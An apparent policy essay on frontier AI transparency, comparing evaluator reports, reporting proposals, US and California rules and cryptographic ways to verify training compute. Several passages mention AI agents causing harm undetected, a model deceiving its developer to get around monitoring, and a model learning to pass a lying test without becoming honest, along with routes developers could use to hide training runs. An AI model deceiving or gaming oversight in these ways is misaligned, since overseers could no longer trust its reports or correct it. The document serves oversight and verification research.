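A government can learn from an industry-wide finding that a danger exists. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments is a reason to write rules or fund research, whichever company's agents were the most worrying. Anonymised government summaries could serve the same purpose. But a regulator needs the company's name to get a weak safeguard fixed, and customers need it to avoid that company.

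Pooling also weakens the incentive to improve. Suppose METR scored each of the four companies on safety and published only the average. If one company's score rose or fell by 20 points, the average would move by only 5, and the company would share the credit or blame with its three rivals.

The joint report does name Anthropic in some findings. These come from a separate project, started by an Anthropic employee, in which a METR researcher worked inside the company to test how well it monitors its AI agents. Anthropic therefore faced public scrutiny of its weaknesses partly because it had given METR more access. The other three companies may have had similar or worse weaknesses, but readers could not compare the four companies.

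Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. She also wants companies to learn enough about one another's safety practices to try them on their own systems. When a disclosure helps rivals copy a safety measure, that is an advantage. Cotra writes that companies have tried sharing such evidence privately but that this is very difficult in practice, citing social and legal obstacles. A pooled report could describe each safety method in detail without naming the company that uses it. Rivals could then copy the method, though the public still wouldn't know which companies lacked it.

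METR's private reports could reveal the names missing from the joint report. A regulator could read all four in confidence, or a company with good results could publish its own. If three companies published theirs, readers could compare them with the joint report and work out much of what METR had learned about the fourth. The fourth company would then gain less from keeping its report private, and doing so would make people suspicious.

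## Tiered reporting proposals and US reporting rules

METR could write its joint report only because four companies agreed to take part. A government can compel companies to report. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several schemes that would give officials, rival developers, independent experts and the public different levels of detail. The United States has tried little of this. A federal duty to report large training runs lasted less than fifteen months, California's law requires safety documents but hardly any training information, and the federal arrangements of 2026 are voluntary.

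### Differential disclosure

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose "differential disclosure", in which only governments would receive training information. Developers would tell them about the architecture, compute, data, reward functions and training techniques of their models, including those still in training or planned. Other developers and independent experts, but not the public, would receive safety information, such as test results, incidents and safeguards. If someone misused a model, for example, the report to other developers would describe the misuse but leave out the model's design, data and compute.

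A developer would receive its rivals' safety reports only if it contributed its own. To protect reputations, the intermediary could remove developers' names from the copies sent to rivals and experts, but not from those sent to governments. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers could sometimes guess the developer from the tests it ran. They also suggest that developers pay a bond when they join and get it back in stages if they report in good faith. Someone would have to judge whether each developer had reported in good faith.

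Safety information is hard to separate from training information. Under the proposal's appendix on biological risks, developers would give a full list of the biology data used in training only to governments, but they would tell both governments and rivals about decisions to leave dangerous papers out of the data. Rivals would also learn when a model had shown an ability to plan over long periods or find new software vulnerabilities. As with OpenAI's loss curve, news that something is possible can lead a rival to pursue it. A warning about a dangerous ability is probably worth this risk, but the safety reports do have some replication value.

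Kolt and colleagues leave the timing open. Developers might report a fixed number of days before release, or whenever a model crosses a risk threshold.

### A national registry

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and check its entry twice a year. The entry would give the number of parameters, the compute used in training and later stages, the amount, type and origin of the data, a high-level description of the architecture and general information about the hardware. It would also cover security and test results. Registration would not be a licence, and developers could limit full entries to the most capable models in each family.

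Officials would get compute figures for every registered model without having to ask, whereas the EU's AI Office must request its form. A registry would therefore accumulate the long series of figures that researchers want, but McKernon and colleagues recommend keeping the registry "pragmatically confidential", so researchers outside government might not see the figures.

The proposal would enforce registration through fines based on turnover and a requirement that companies verify that the frontier models they use are registered. Those companies would therefore need to be able to check whether a model is in the registry. If the registry covered every model above a published compute threshold and no others, they would also learn whether each model they checked was above the threshold.

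### Reporting before training starts

A registry that developers update before release misses models that they use only internally. Belfield wants companies to report before training begins. He lists eight kinds of information they could share:

- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute
- a description of the data
- the expected level of capability and risk
- plans for monitoring the model during training
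- the location, ownership, power source and size of the computing cluster
- security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Several of these are most useful together. Suppose the developer of the invented model from section one tells its government to expect a 90-day run of 3×10^25 FLOP. At the chip speed used there, the run needs about 9,600 H100s. If the developer also reports a cluster of 50,000 H100s, officials can calculate that the whole cluster could perform about 1.6×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough to cross the 10^26 threshold in American rules. The other chips may be serving customers, but officials would know to ask about them.

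Belfield thinks reporting would be a small burden, because a company planning such an expensive run already has the information. He is less definite about who should receive it. He says the commercial risks of disclosing dates, compute and data must be weighed against the benefits to the public. He leans towards naming testers publicly, which companies usually do after training anyway. He would give governments the full details of security, and of a cluster's location if publishing it would increase risk, but he notes that very large clusters are increasingly easy to identify from satellite images.

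A public statement about testing, made before training begins, also lets outsiders check later whether the company did what it said. If a company promised its testers eight weeks and gave them two, anyone could compare the promise with the documents published at release.

### METR's proposals and internal models

METR made a similar argument about timing in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It wanted developers to be more open about unreleased models, but accepted that they need not share everything and that openness can conflict with security. METR's June 2025 note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* covers the information outsiders need in order to see those risks.

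METR's 2026 proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, is more concrete. Developers would work with METR to produce and publicly share evidence on misbehaviour by internal models, whether AI agents inside a company could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up research. Training information matters because it helps people interpret other evidence. For example, METR wants to know whether training may hide signs of worse misbehaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model until its agents stop lying on a test, then reports that lying has become rare. The model may have become honest or may have learned to pass the test. Knowing what the training rewarded would help an evaluator tell which, whereas a compute figure would not.

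*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on internal models. It identifies what developers should disclose about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and discusses how to reduce the risks of disclosure. Its framework is meant for both public documents and the private reports that new laws require.

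### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | Who would see training compute | When | What the public would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Governments | During or before training, exact timing open | Nothing required |
| McKernon and colleagues | The national registry | Before release | Perhaps whether a model is registered |
| Belfield | Home governments, possibly everyone | Before training | Possibly compute and dates, plus who will test the model |
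| METR, 2026 | The evaluator, if it needs the figure | While the developer uses the model internally | Evidence and conclusions about risk |

The proposals differ most on whether compute should be secret. Kolt and colleagues treat it like reward functions and training techniques, details that could save a rival months of experiments. But a compute figure reveals almost nothing about method, so Belfield seems right to consider publishing it, at least after training. The expected end date of a training run is more sensitive than its compute.

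Timing also matters a lot. Suppose a developer trains a model from January to March, uses it internally from April and releases it in October. Under Belfield's proposal, the government would know about the model before January, but a registry might not contain it until late September, after the developer had used it for nearly six months.

Sending safety information directly to rivals could also raise antitrust questions. Belfield thinks publishing sensitive information or giving it to a government should not raise them. He suggests that rivals exchange security information only through a third party or a government process. Kolt and colleagues' system for sharing safety information would carry less antitrust risk if it did the same.

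*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan that calls for full disclosure instead of tiers, as part of an agreement between the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, such as training code, and could run the same experiments. Full publication would make copying easy, but the agreement is meant to stop countries and companies from racing ahead with what they copy. Without such an agreement, publishing everything would help the least careful developer as much as anyone else.

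### The federal reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to Kolt and colleagues' proposal. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to report their activities in training models with more than 10^26 operations, who owned and possessed the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Kolt and colleagues point out that the order did not specify exactly what a report had to contain.

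The Commerce Department proposed more detailed rules in September 2024. In a passage Belfield quotes, the department explained that it was asking about cybersecurity because the government could not rely on a model unless it knew that attackers would find it hard to disable or manipulate. The reports were meant to help the government defend the country, and the order did not require officials to publish even a summary.

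President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised its rules. The reporting duty may have covered few completed models by then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later, was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Anthropic. But developers also had to report planned training runs, so the government lost its advance notice of larger models as companies were preparing to train them.

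### What California requires

California passed its own law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles one of the ambiguities in section one. For example, a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP in pretraining and 8×10^25 in those later stages is a frontier model under the Act. The definition does not mention compute used to generate artificial data.

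Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the day of a frontier model's release |
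| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
| Anonymised incident summary | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature and governor | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

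The transparency report covers the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It also gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. No developer has to disclose parameters, data or compute, including the compute figure that determines whether the Act applies to a model.

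This matters because so many models may be near or below the threshold. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If it counted compute the way the Act does, it had no duty under the Act to publish transparency reports for those models. Californian officials could not confirm this from the documents they receive. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year and consider whether people outside a company can verify which models are covered. Requiring companies to report the order of magnitude of training compute from the EU form, rounded down, would help and take little extra work.

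The Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit by the state's attorney general might hurt a company's reputation more than its finances. The Act also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, so officials may learn of problems that a developer does not report.

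### Redactions and the yearly summary

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore tell a redacted document from a complete one, and the attorney general may be able to get the original in a later lawsuit.

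But the Act does not require anyone outside the company to check redactions before publication, nor does it require the developer to say whether they affect the document's conclusions. METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic's redactions affected the conclusions. California could add the same protection by having an outside evaluator read the original and certify that the published version is not misleading.

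The yearly summary will cover only "critical safety incidents", which the Act defines narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the near misses that METR charted in its joint report would fall outside these definitions.

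The first summary may cover very few incidents, which would make anonymity hard to preserve. If it describes a single fatal incident, anyone who follows the news will probably know which company was involved. The Office of Emergency Services must also leave out information that would compromise trade secrets or security, so it might describe a rare incident only vaguely. Combining several years of incidents would protect companies better, but the public would wait longer for a warning.

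Information from the confidential summaries of risk from internal use may never reach the public. The Act exempts the summaries from California's public records law, and the yearly summary has to cover only incidents. The office does not have to publish even the number of warnings it receives that internal models are becoming more dangerous.

An analysis for a California Assembly committee describes an earlier draft that went further than the final Act. The draft directed the attorney general to publish a yearly summary of incidents and whistleblower reports. The final Act requires two offices to send separate reports to the legislature and governor, but does not require them to post the reports online. The draft also required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final Act does not require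 audits.

### Early access and the White House Accord

In June 2026 the federal government returned to the subject with an executive order calling for a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

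Officials with early access to a model can learn what it does, but they cannot measure its training compute or identify its training data just by using it. Because the terms of access are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether developers also disclose this information, which officials see it, or what happens after a bad result. The administration could publish the terms without revealing anything about a model, so the usual reasons for protecting training information do not justify keeping the terms secret.

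On 29 September 2026 the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with AI companies, the Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force that followed, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

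The companies pledged in the Accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the task force and company leaders set dates for four goals of the agreement, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for internal control standards and for reviews by their boards.

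The companies will therefore have to hire auditors before they have agreed on the standards. California's draft would have given the auditing profession more than four years to develop, while the Accord's signatories have had about three months. Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own procedure, but they cannot yet check whether the procedure is good enough.

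Some facts about training are much easier to audit. An auditor could compare a compute figure with the records of the chips used, or check whether a company reported its expected end date honestly. The companies could start with these facts while evaluators develop better methods for the harder ones. However, none of the deadlines covers publishing the auditors' findings, and the public would learn little from a confidential audit beyond the fact that it took place.

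### When the government is the intermediary

A government's main advantage over METR is that it can demand an answer. METR could only report that Anthropic had dropped the planned check of how it divided its compute. A regulator with legal powers could have insisted on the check and punished a false answer. It could also stop companies with bad results from withdrawing.

Officials may still be less useful to the public than an evaluator with fewer powers. METR publishes assessments because informing the public is part of its purpose. The 2023 order gave officials confidential access to training information but no duty to publish, and the 2026 framework may have done the same. Officials can have good reasons for silence, such as keeping a dangerous weakness from attackers. They may also want to avoid embarrassing companies they see as partners, or exposing their own failure to act on a warning.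 Secrecy may become the default because one of the task force's leaders is an intelligence chief.

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities a government recipient needs: good information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. California's Office of Emergency Services has clear legal authority to receive reports, but it mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it will probably need to recruit AI specialists to assess the reports and avoid missing important ones.

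Leaks are a problem for any intermediary. Besides the May 2026 attempt to reach its internal data, METR disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. A government holding figures from every frontier developer would be a more valuable target. Under SB 53, only staff who need internal-use reports can access them, and Kolt and colleagues suggest giving different information to different agencies.

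Dividing a report among agencies reduces the damage from a leak but makes the information less useful. Suppose five agencies each have an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% whether each agency holds the full report or a different fifth of it, but if the report is divided, any one leak exposes only a fifth. However, an agency that sees only the compute figure cannot compare it with the length of the run or the size of the cluster. One small team should be able to see all the figures needed for that comparison, while details of methods and locks stay elsewhere. Following McKernon and colleagues' principle of collecting only what the registry needs would also reduce the amount of information that could leak.

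An intermediary created by executive order can disappear with a change of president, as happened in 2025. A statute is harder to undo, but federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident reporting rules, but only if the standard is at least substantially equivalent, and it must withdraw that acceptance if the standard no longer meets that test. Developers that sell in Europe will still have to keep records for the AI Office even if federal or California rules change.

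A legal duty to publish summaries would address both secrecy and the loss of a mandate, since later officials cannot easily take back figures that researchers already have. To be useful, the law would need to set a publication date and specify what the summaries contain. For example, Congress could require developers to report the compute used for each completed model and require an agency to publish a yearly count of models in three ranges: 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, 10^26 to 10^27, and above 10^27. The agency could also publish how many developers reported and how many it asked to correct their figures.

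Suppose the counts were 14, 6 and 1. Researchers could see how the frontier was shifting from year to year, and legislators could see how many models a threshold of 10^26 would miss. A rival would learn that someone had completed a run costing at least $1.4 billion at the prices in section one. Only a few companies could afford that, so the rival might guess which one. The agency could avoid this by merging the top two ranges until at least three developers had models in the highest range, but this would hide the first very large run from the public. The agency could tell the legislature about that run in confidence, so that officials outside the administration would know about it.

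## Proving a fact about training without revealing the data

A government agency has to receive exact compute figures before it can publish counts or ranges, so it could leak or misuse the exact figures. METR could likewise leak or misuse the records it reads at Anthropic. Cryptography and specialised chips could let a developer prove that a figure is below a limit without giving the figure to anyone. Researchers have tested parts of this on small models, but no published test has proved a fact about the training of a frontier model.

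### The five parts of structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) set out the general theory in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They start from the copy problem, which is that anyone who shares information loses control over what the recipient does with it. They also describe the bundling problem, which is that one fact is difficult to share on its own because the recipient often can't trust it without seeing the facts around it. For example, a developer that wants to show it stayed under a compute limit might have to hand over its training logs, which also reveal its dates, chips and failed runs.

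Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. They added the edit problem, in which whoever holds the information can alter it before passing it on. Both papers divide a well-designed information flow into five parts and compare them to sending a letter.

| Part | What it means | In a letter | When a developer proves a run took under 10^26 FLOP |
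|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without reading it | The envelope | A computer adds up the training logs, but its operator can't read them |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work backwards from the result | Leaving private matters out | The regulator learns "yes" and can't deduce the figure |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The signature | The chips have signed the records of their hours |
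| Output verification | The recipient can check how someone processed it | The wax seal | The regulator can confirm which program produced the answer |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake controls how the flow may change | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the question alone |

Output privacy is easy to lose if the regulator can ask repeated questions. Suppose it knows that a training run used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and asks whether the figure is above the logarithmic midpoint of that range. If it repeats the question for each narrower range, every answer halves the range on a logarithmic scale, and after seven questions it would know the figure to within about 2%. The two sides therefore must agree in advance on how many questions the regulator may ask, which is a matter of flow governance.

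An outside auditor could read the logs and report only the conclusion, but then someone has to check that the auditor is honest and careful. Trask and Bluemke's papers call this the recursive oversight problem, or "who watches the watchers?" Bluemke and colleagues argue that combining output verification with input privacy can solve it. An auditor could run a test on data it never sees, learn only the result, and confirm that the test ran correctly. Even a small organisation could then do the work, because the developer would not have to trust it with secrets. But both sides would still have to trust whoever made the chips and wrote the software.

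The technology also can't verify that the program measures the right thing. If the program counted only pretraining compute, a developer could truthfully prove that its count was below 10^26 FLOP even if later training stages pushed the total above that. The regulator should therefore choose the counting rule.

### Proving that a run stayed under the limit

The invented model from section one took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, or about 21 million H100-hours. Its developer wants to prove that the run used less than 10^26 FLOP without revealing anything else.

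The developer begins by committing to its training logs. It runs them through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, and publishes the string. Changing a single character of the logs would produce a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the logs from the string alone. The developer can also hash the records in a branching structure called a Merkle tree, which lets it reveal one record later and show that it belonged to the original set. It should also mix a secret random number into the data before hashing. Otherwise, an outsider who suspected that a file held only a compute figure could hash all 90 values from 10^25 up to 10^26 that have two significant digits and see which one matched.

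If the hash function is secure, the published string proves that the developer hasn't changed the logs since publishing it, but the logs may have been false from the start. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that link a training log, the chip type and the start and end times to a specific model file. A signature shows who made a claim and which model it concerns, but a developer can still sign a false claim.

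The chips can provide evidence that is harder to fake. Some chips contain a secret key from the manufacturer and use it to sign statements about the software they are running, a process called attestation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building on such features to produce a receipt for each job.

Receipts for 21 million chip-hours are almost enough proof. At an H100's usual peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations a second, the chips could have done at most 7.5×10^25 operations in that time, so the developer doesn't need to reveal how efficiently it used them. But an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the maximum to 1.5×10^26, so the receipts also have to record the number format. A developer with the same efficiency and a run above about 4×10^25 FLOP would also have to prove its actual speed.

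The receipts prove that genuine chips reported those hours, assuming that nobody has tampered with the chips or stolen their keys. That is a large assumption when the developer keeps the chips in its own building. *PAL\*M* (2026), which describes a system for attesting to the properties of models and their data, cites an attack called TEE.fail that breaks such protections by intercepting traffic to a computer's memory. A data centre could sign for the hours instead, but this adds little assurance if the developer owns the data centre.

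The last step is to calculate the answer in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a program, and the enclave signs a hash of the software it is running so that both can check that it is the one they agreed on. Each then enters a balance. The program outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

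In the compute case, the regulator's input is the limit rather than a bank balance. The program checks the logs against the published hash, checks the chips' signatures, adds up the hours and outputs yes or no. The result is reliable if the chip manufacturer and the cloud company haven't colluded and the program has no flaws. A dishonest developer could more easily give the program false or incomplete records than break the enclave.

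A zero-knowledge proof can replace the enclave. The developer does the calculation itself and produces a mathematical proof that the logs behind the published hash add up to less than 10^26 FLOP. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the logs or trusting the computer that made it. If 9,600 chips each issued one receipt a day for 90 days, adding up the 864,000 receipts would take a tiny amount of computation compared with the training itself. But the proof can't show that the receipts are genuine unless it also covers the chips' signatures, and those depend on the same hardware as before.

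### Computing that the developer never declared

Even a correct calculation covers only the chips in the logs. The developer could do another 8×10^25 FLOP of training on chips it rents elsewhere and leave those chips out of the logs. It could also record training as serving customers, or start from a model it had secretly trained earlier and declare only the final part of the training. Anyone who received a dishonest "yes" could not tell it from an honest one.

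To rule out hidden training, the developer has to show what the rest of its chips were used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The developer explains the use of so many of its chip-hours that too few remain for a large training run. The 50,000 H100s in the previous section could perform about 1.6×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The declared run used 3×10^25 FLOP, so another 7×10^25 would bring the model to the limit. The developer can therefore leave about 45% of its capacity unexplained.

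The largest developers could leave a much smaller share of their computing unaccounted for. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100s for Anthropic implies about 3.7×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and 7×10^25 is 2% of that. To prove that one model was under 10^26 FLOP, a developer of that size would have to account for the other 98% of its computing, or 99.5% over a whole year. This seems much harder than proving anything about the declared run, because the developer would need reliable records of every experiment and every chip that serves customers.

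A verifier can check the descriptions of those jobs by rerunning parts of the jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes choosing the parts at random, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests rerunning them in a data centre that both sides trust. The second paper also describes a physical alternative, in which the operator divides chips into small groups and makes the connections between groups too slow to train one large model across them. The operator would then have less to explain, but the chips would also be less useful for honest research.

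Compute accounting works only if the verifier knows how many chips the developer has, including rented ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways of enforcing international agreements, covers specialised AI chips but leaves consumer graphics cards to later research. A company probably couldn't hide a competitive frontier training run on consumer graphics cards, but it could plausibly hide specialised chips by renting them through a subsidiary abroad.

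### Shavit's chip inspections

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model), Shavit (2023) proposed a complete system for catching hidden training runs. Governments would track AI chips from the factory and keep a register of their owners. At random moments, each chip would save a copy of whatever part of a model was in its memory and store a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips. For every hash they found, the developer would have to produce the history of a training run that led to that copy.

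Shavit calculated how many inspections this would take. With a limit of 1.27×10^26 FLOP, a developer training with twice that amount would need about 4,030 H100s running for a year to do the second half. If it owns 100,000 chips, each inspection has a 4% chance of picking one of those 4,030. If chips save a copy every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that the chosen chip saved at least one copy in the past 30 days. The chance that 60 inspections in a year all miss is (1 − 0.04 × 0.95)^60, or about 10%.

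By the same formula, a developer with 1.19 million chips would need a manageable 700 or so inspections a year. However, Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. Copies from the first half of such a run are legal, so a developer that goes slightly over the limit will probably escape detection. The regulator could set its inspection limit at half the legal one, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

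The design assumes that chips have the necessary security features, which many older ones lack. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat those features, but expects inspectors to be able to find the damage. Companies that voluntarily published hashed training histories would show that the technique works, but not that they had no secret models.

### Checking a training history

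Shavit left open how to tell a true training history from a fake one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) offered a partial answer in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives a verifier its data, its code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier can then rely on models briefly memorising what they have just seen. If the developer trained on a passage between two checkpoints, the model's loss on that passage should fall by more than its loss on text it has never seen.

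This test needs about 1% of the data and uses about 1.3% of the original training compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the test would cost about $1.8 million at the prices in section one. The developer also has to derive the model's starting values and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. This makes it very hard to invent a different dataset that produces the same model, and stops the developer from secretly starting with a model it has already trained.

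The test can't detect extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. Large additions still show up as unusually big changes between checkpoints, or when the verifier repeats that part of the training, but a modest addition in a few places can go unnoticed. This is a serious weakness for someone checking copyright compliance, but it matters less for checking a compute limit, since 1% more data adds only about 1% to the total compute.

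Repeating parts of the training is the most general check, and it is practical if the verifier needs to repeat only a few parts. *SciCheck* (2026) has the developer commit to its checkpoints, then picks the parts at random using a number that didn't exist when the developer committed. If the developer faked 10% of the parts, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of including at least one fake. If it faked only 1%, the verifier needs about 230 checks for the same chance.

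*SciCheck* saves storage by deleting most checkpoints after each pass through the data. This would not help much with a large language model, which may see most of its data only once. Shavit notes that each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

A repeated calculation also never matches the original exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. The verifier has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer might exploit that allowance. *OVIG* (2026), another method based on repeating parts of training, does not cover attacks on the optimiser state, the running record that training uses to decide how far to adjust the model.

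Choi and colleagues' verifier sees the developer's data and model, which a developer wants to avoid. They left that problem to later work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses it for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company records evidence during training, and an enclave later repeats randomly chosen parts. The customer gets the result of the check, but the model never leaves the enclave.

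### The cost of proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could cover the training itself as well as the sum of the receipts. Nobody would then have to repeat the training or trust a chip. But the developer would have to prove every step of training, and proving a step takes far longer than running it.

*zkDL* (2023) and Kaizen (2024) prove individual training steps. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues consider this impractical for large language models. In their method, the developer commits to the finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text.

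| Method | What it checks | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The training data | 1 billion parameters for the memorisation effect, 124 million for most simulated attacks | 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeated training |
| *zkDL* | Each training step | 10 million parameters | Under a second a step |
| Kaizen | Each training step | About 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes a step |
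| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's loss | 13 billion parameters, main operations only | 131 seconds to prove, under half a second to check |

*zkDL* and Kaizen use different networks and kinds of proof, so their proving times aren't directly comparable. Choi and colleagues trained their largest GPT-2 example for 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take 188 days for a network of 10 million parameters. A model with 250 billion parameters is 25,000 times larger.

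If the two sides can agree on an auditor, having the auditor repeat the training takes much less time and storage than producing a zero-knowledge proof. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compares the two approaches on a simple statistical model. Training the model and producing a proof took 72 seconds and 350 megabytes, while training it and having an auditor repeat the work took 7 seconds and 106 kilobytes.

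Liang and colleagues' method could let outsiders check loss curves like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, though it can't show how much compute a developer used. An auditor could choose fresh text after each company had committed to its models, so the companies could not prepare for it. However, the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which frontier developers usually keep secret. The 131 seconds covers only the main operations for 512 tokens of text, and a loss figure worth publishing would need much more text.

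### What nobody has shown at frontier scale

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 model took about 6.5×10^18 FLOP to train, counting six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 15 million times larger. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training. Their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know the data in advance. This limitation has mattered more since 2023, as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning.

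Enclaves have come closer to the necessary scale. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips can attest to their software and encrypt data passing between processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encryption slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all. Those figures are for running finished models. Training involves far more traffic between chips, so the slowdown could be greater.

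Many data centres have enclaves only on their ordinary processors, not on their AI chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside such an enclave as often impractical. Its system runs the heavy calculations on AI chips without enclaves and uses the enclave to check a random sample of those calculations. A frontier developer could use the same approach, but it would need to work across tens of thousands of chips and keep working despite the constant failures of a large run.

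### Pilots with real organisations

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has taken part in two tests of enclaves with AI companies. Both tests were about evaluation, not training information. In an evaluation, the developer wants to hide its model and the evaluator wants to hide its questions.

The first trial took place in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In place of secret material, they used GPT-2, which is public, and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. The computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The team warned that with larger groups of chips, the timing of messages between them could leak information about a model.

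The second test used real secrets. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that two outside bodies had tested a Google DeepMind model without seeing it, and without Google seeing their questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100. The evaluators were AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the test as structured transparency in practice.

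The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Trask and colleagues acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals* that nobody outside Google could inspect all the code that ran the model, because rewriting it with public components would have taken too long. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave's signature. An enclave protects a user if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude, but here the cloud company was also the company under evaluation. A regulator checking a compute limit should insist on a different cloud company or an independent verification service.

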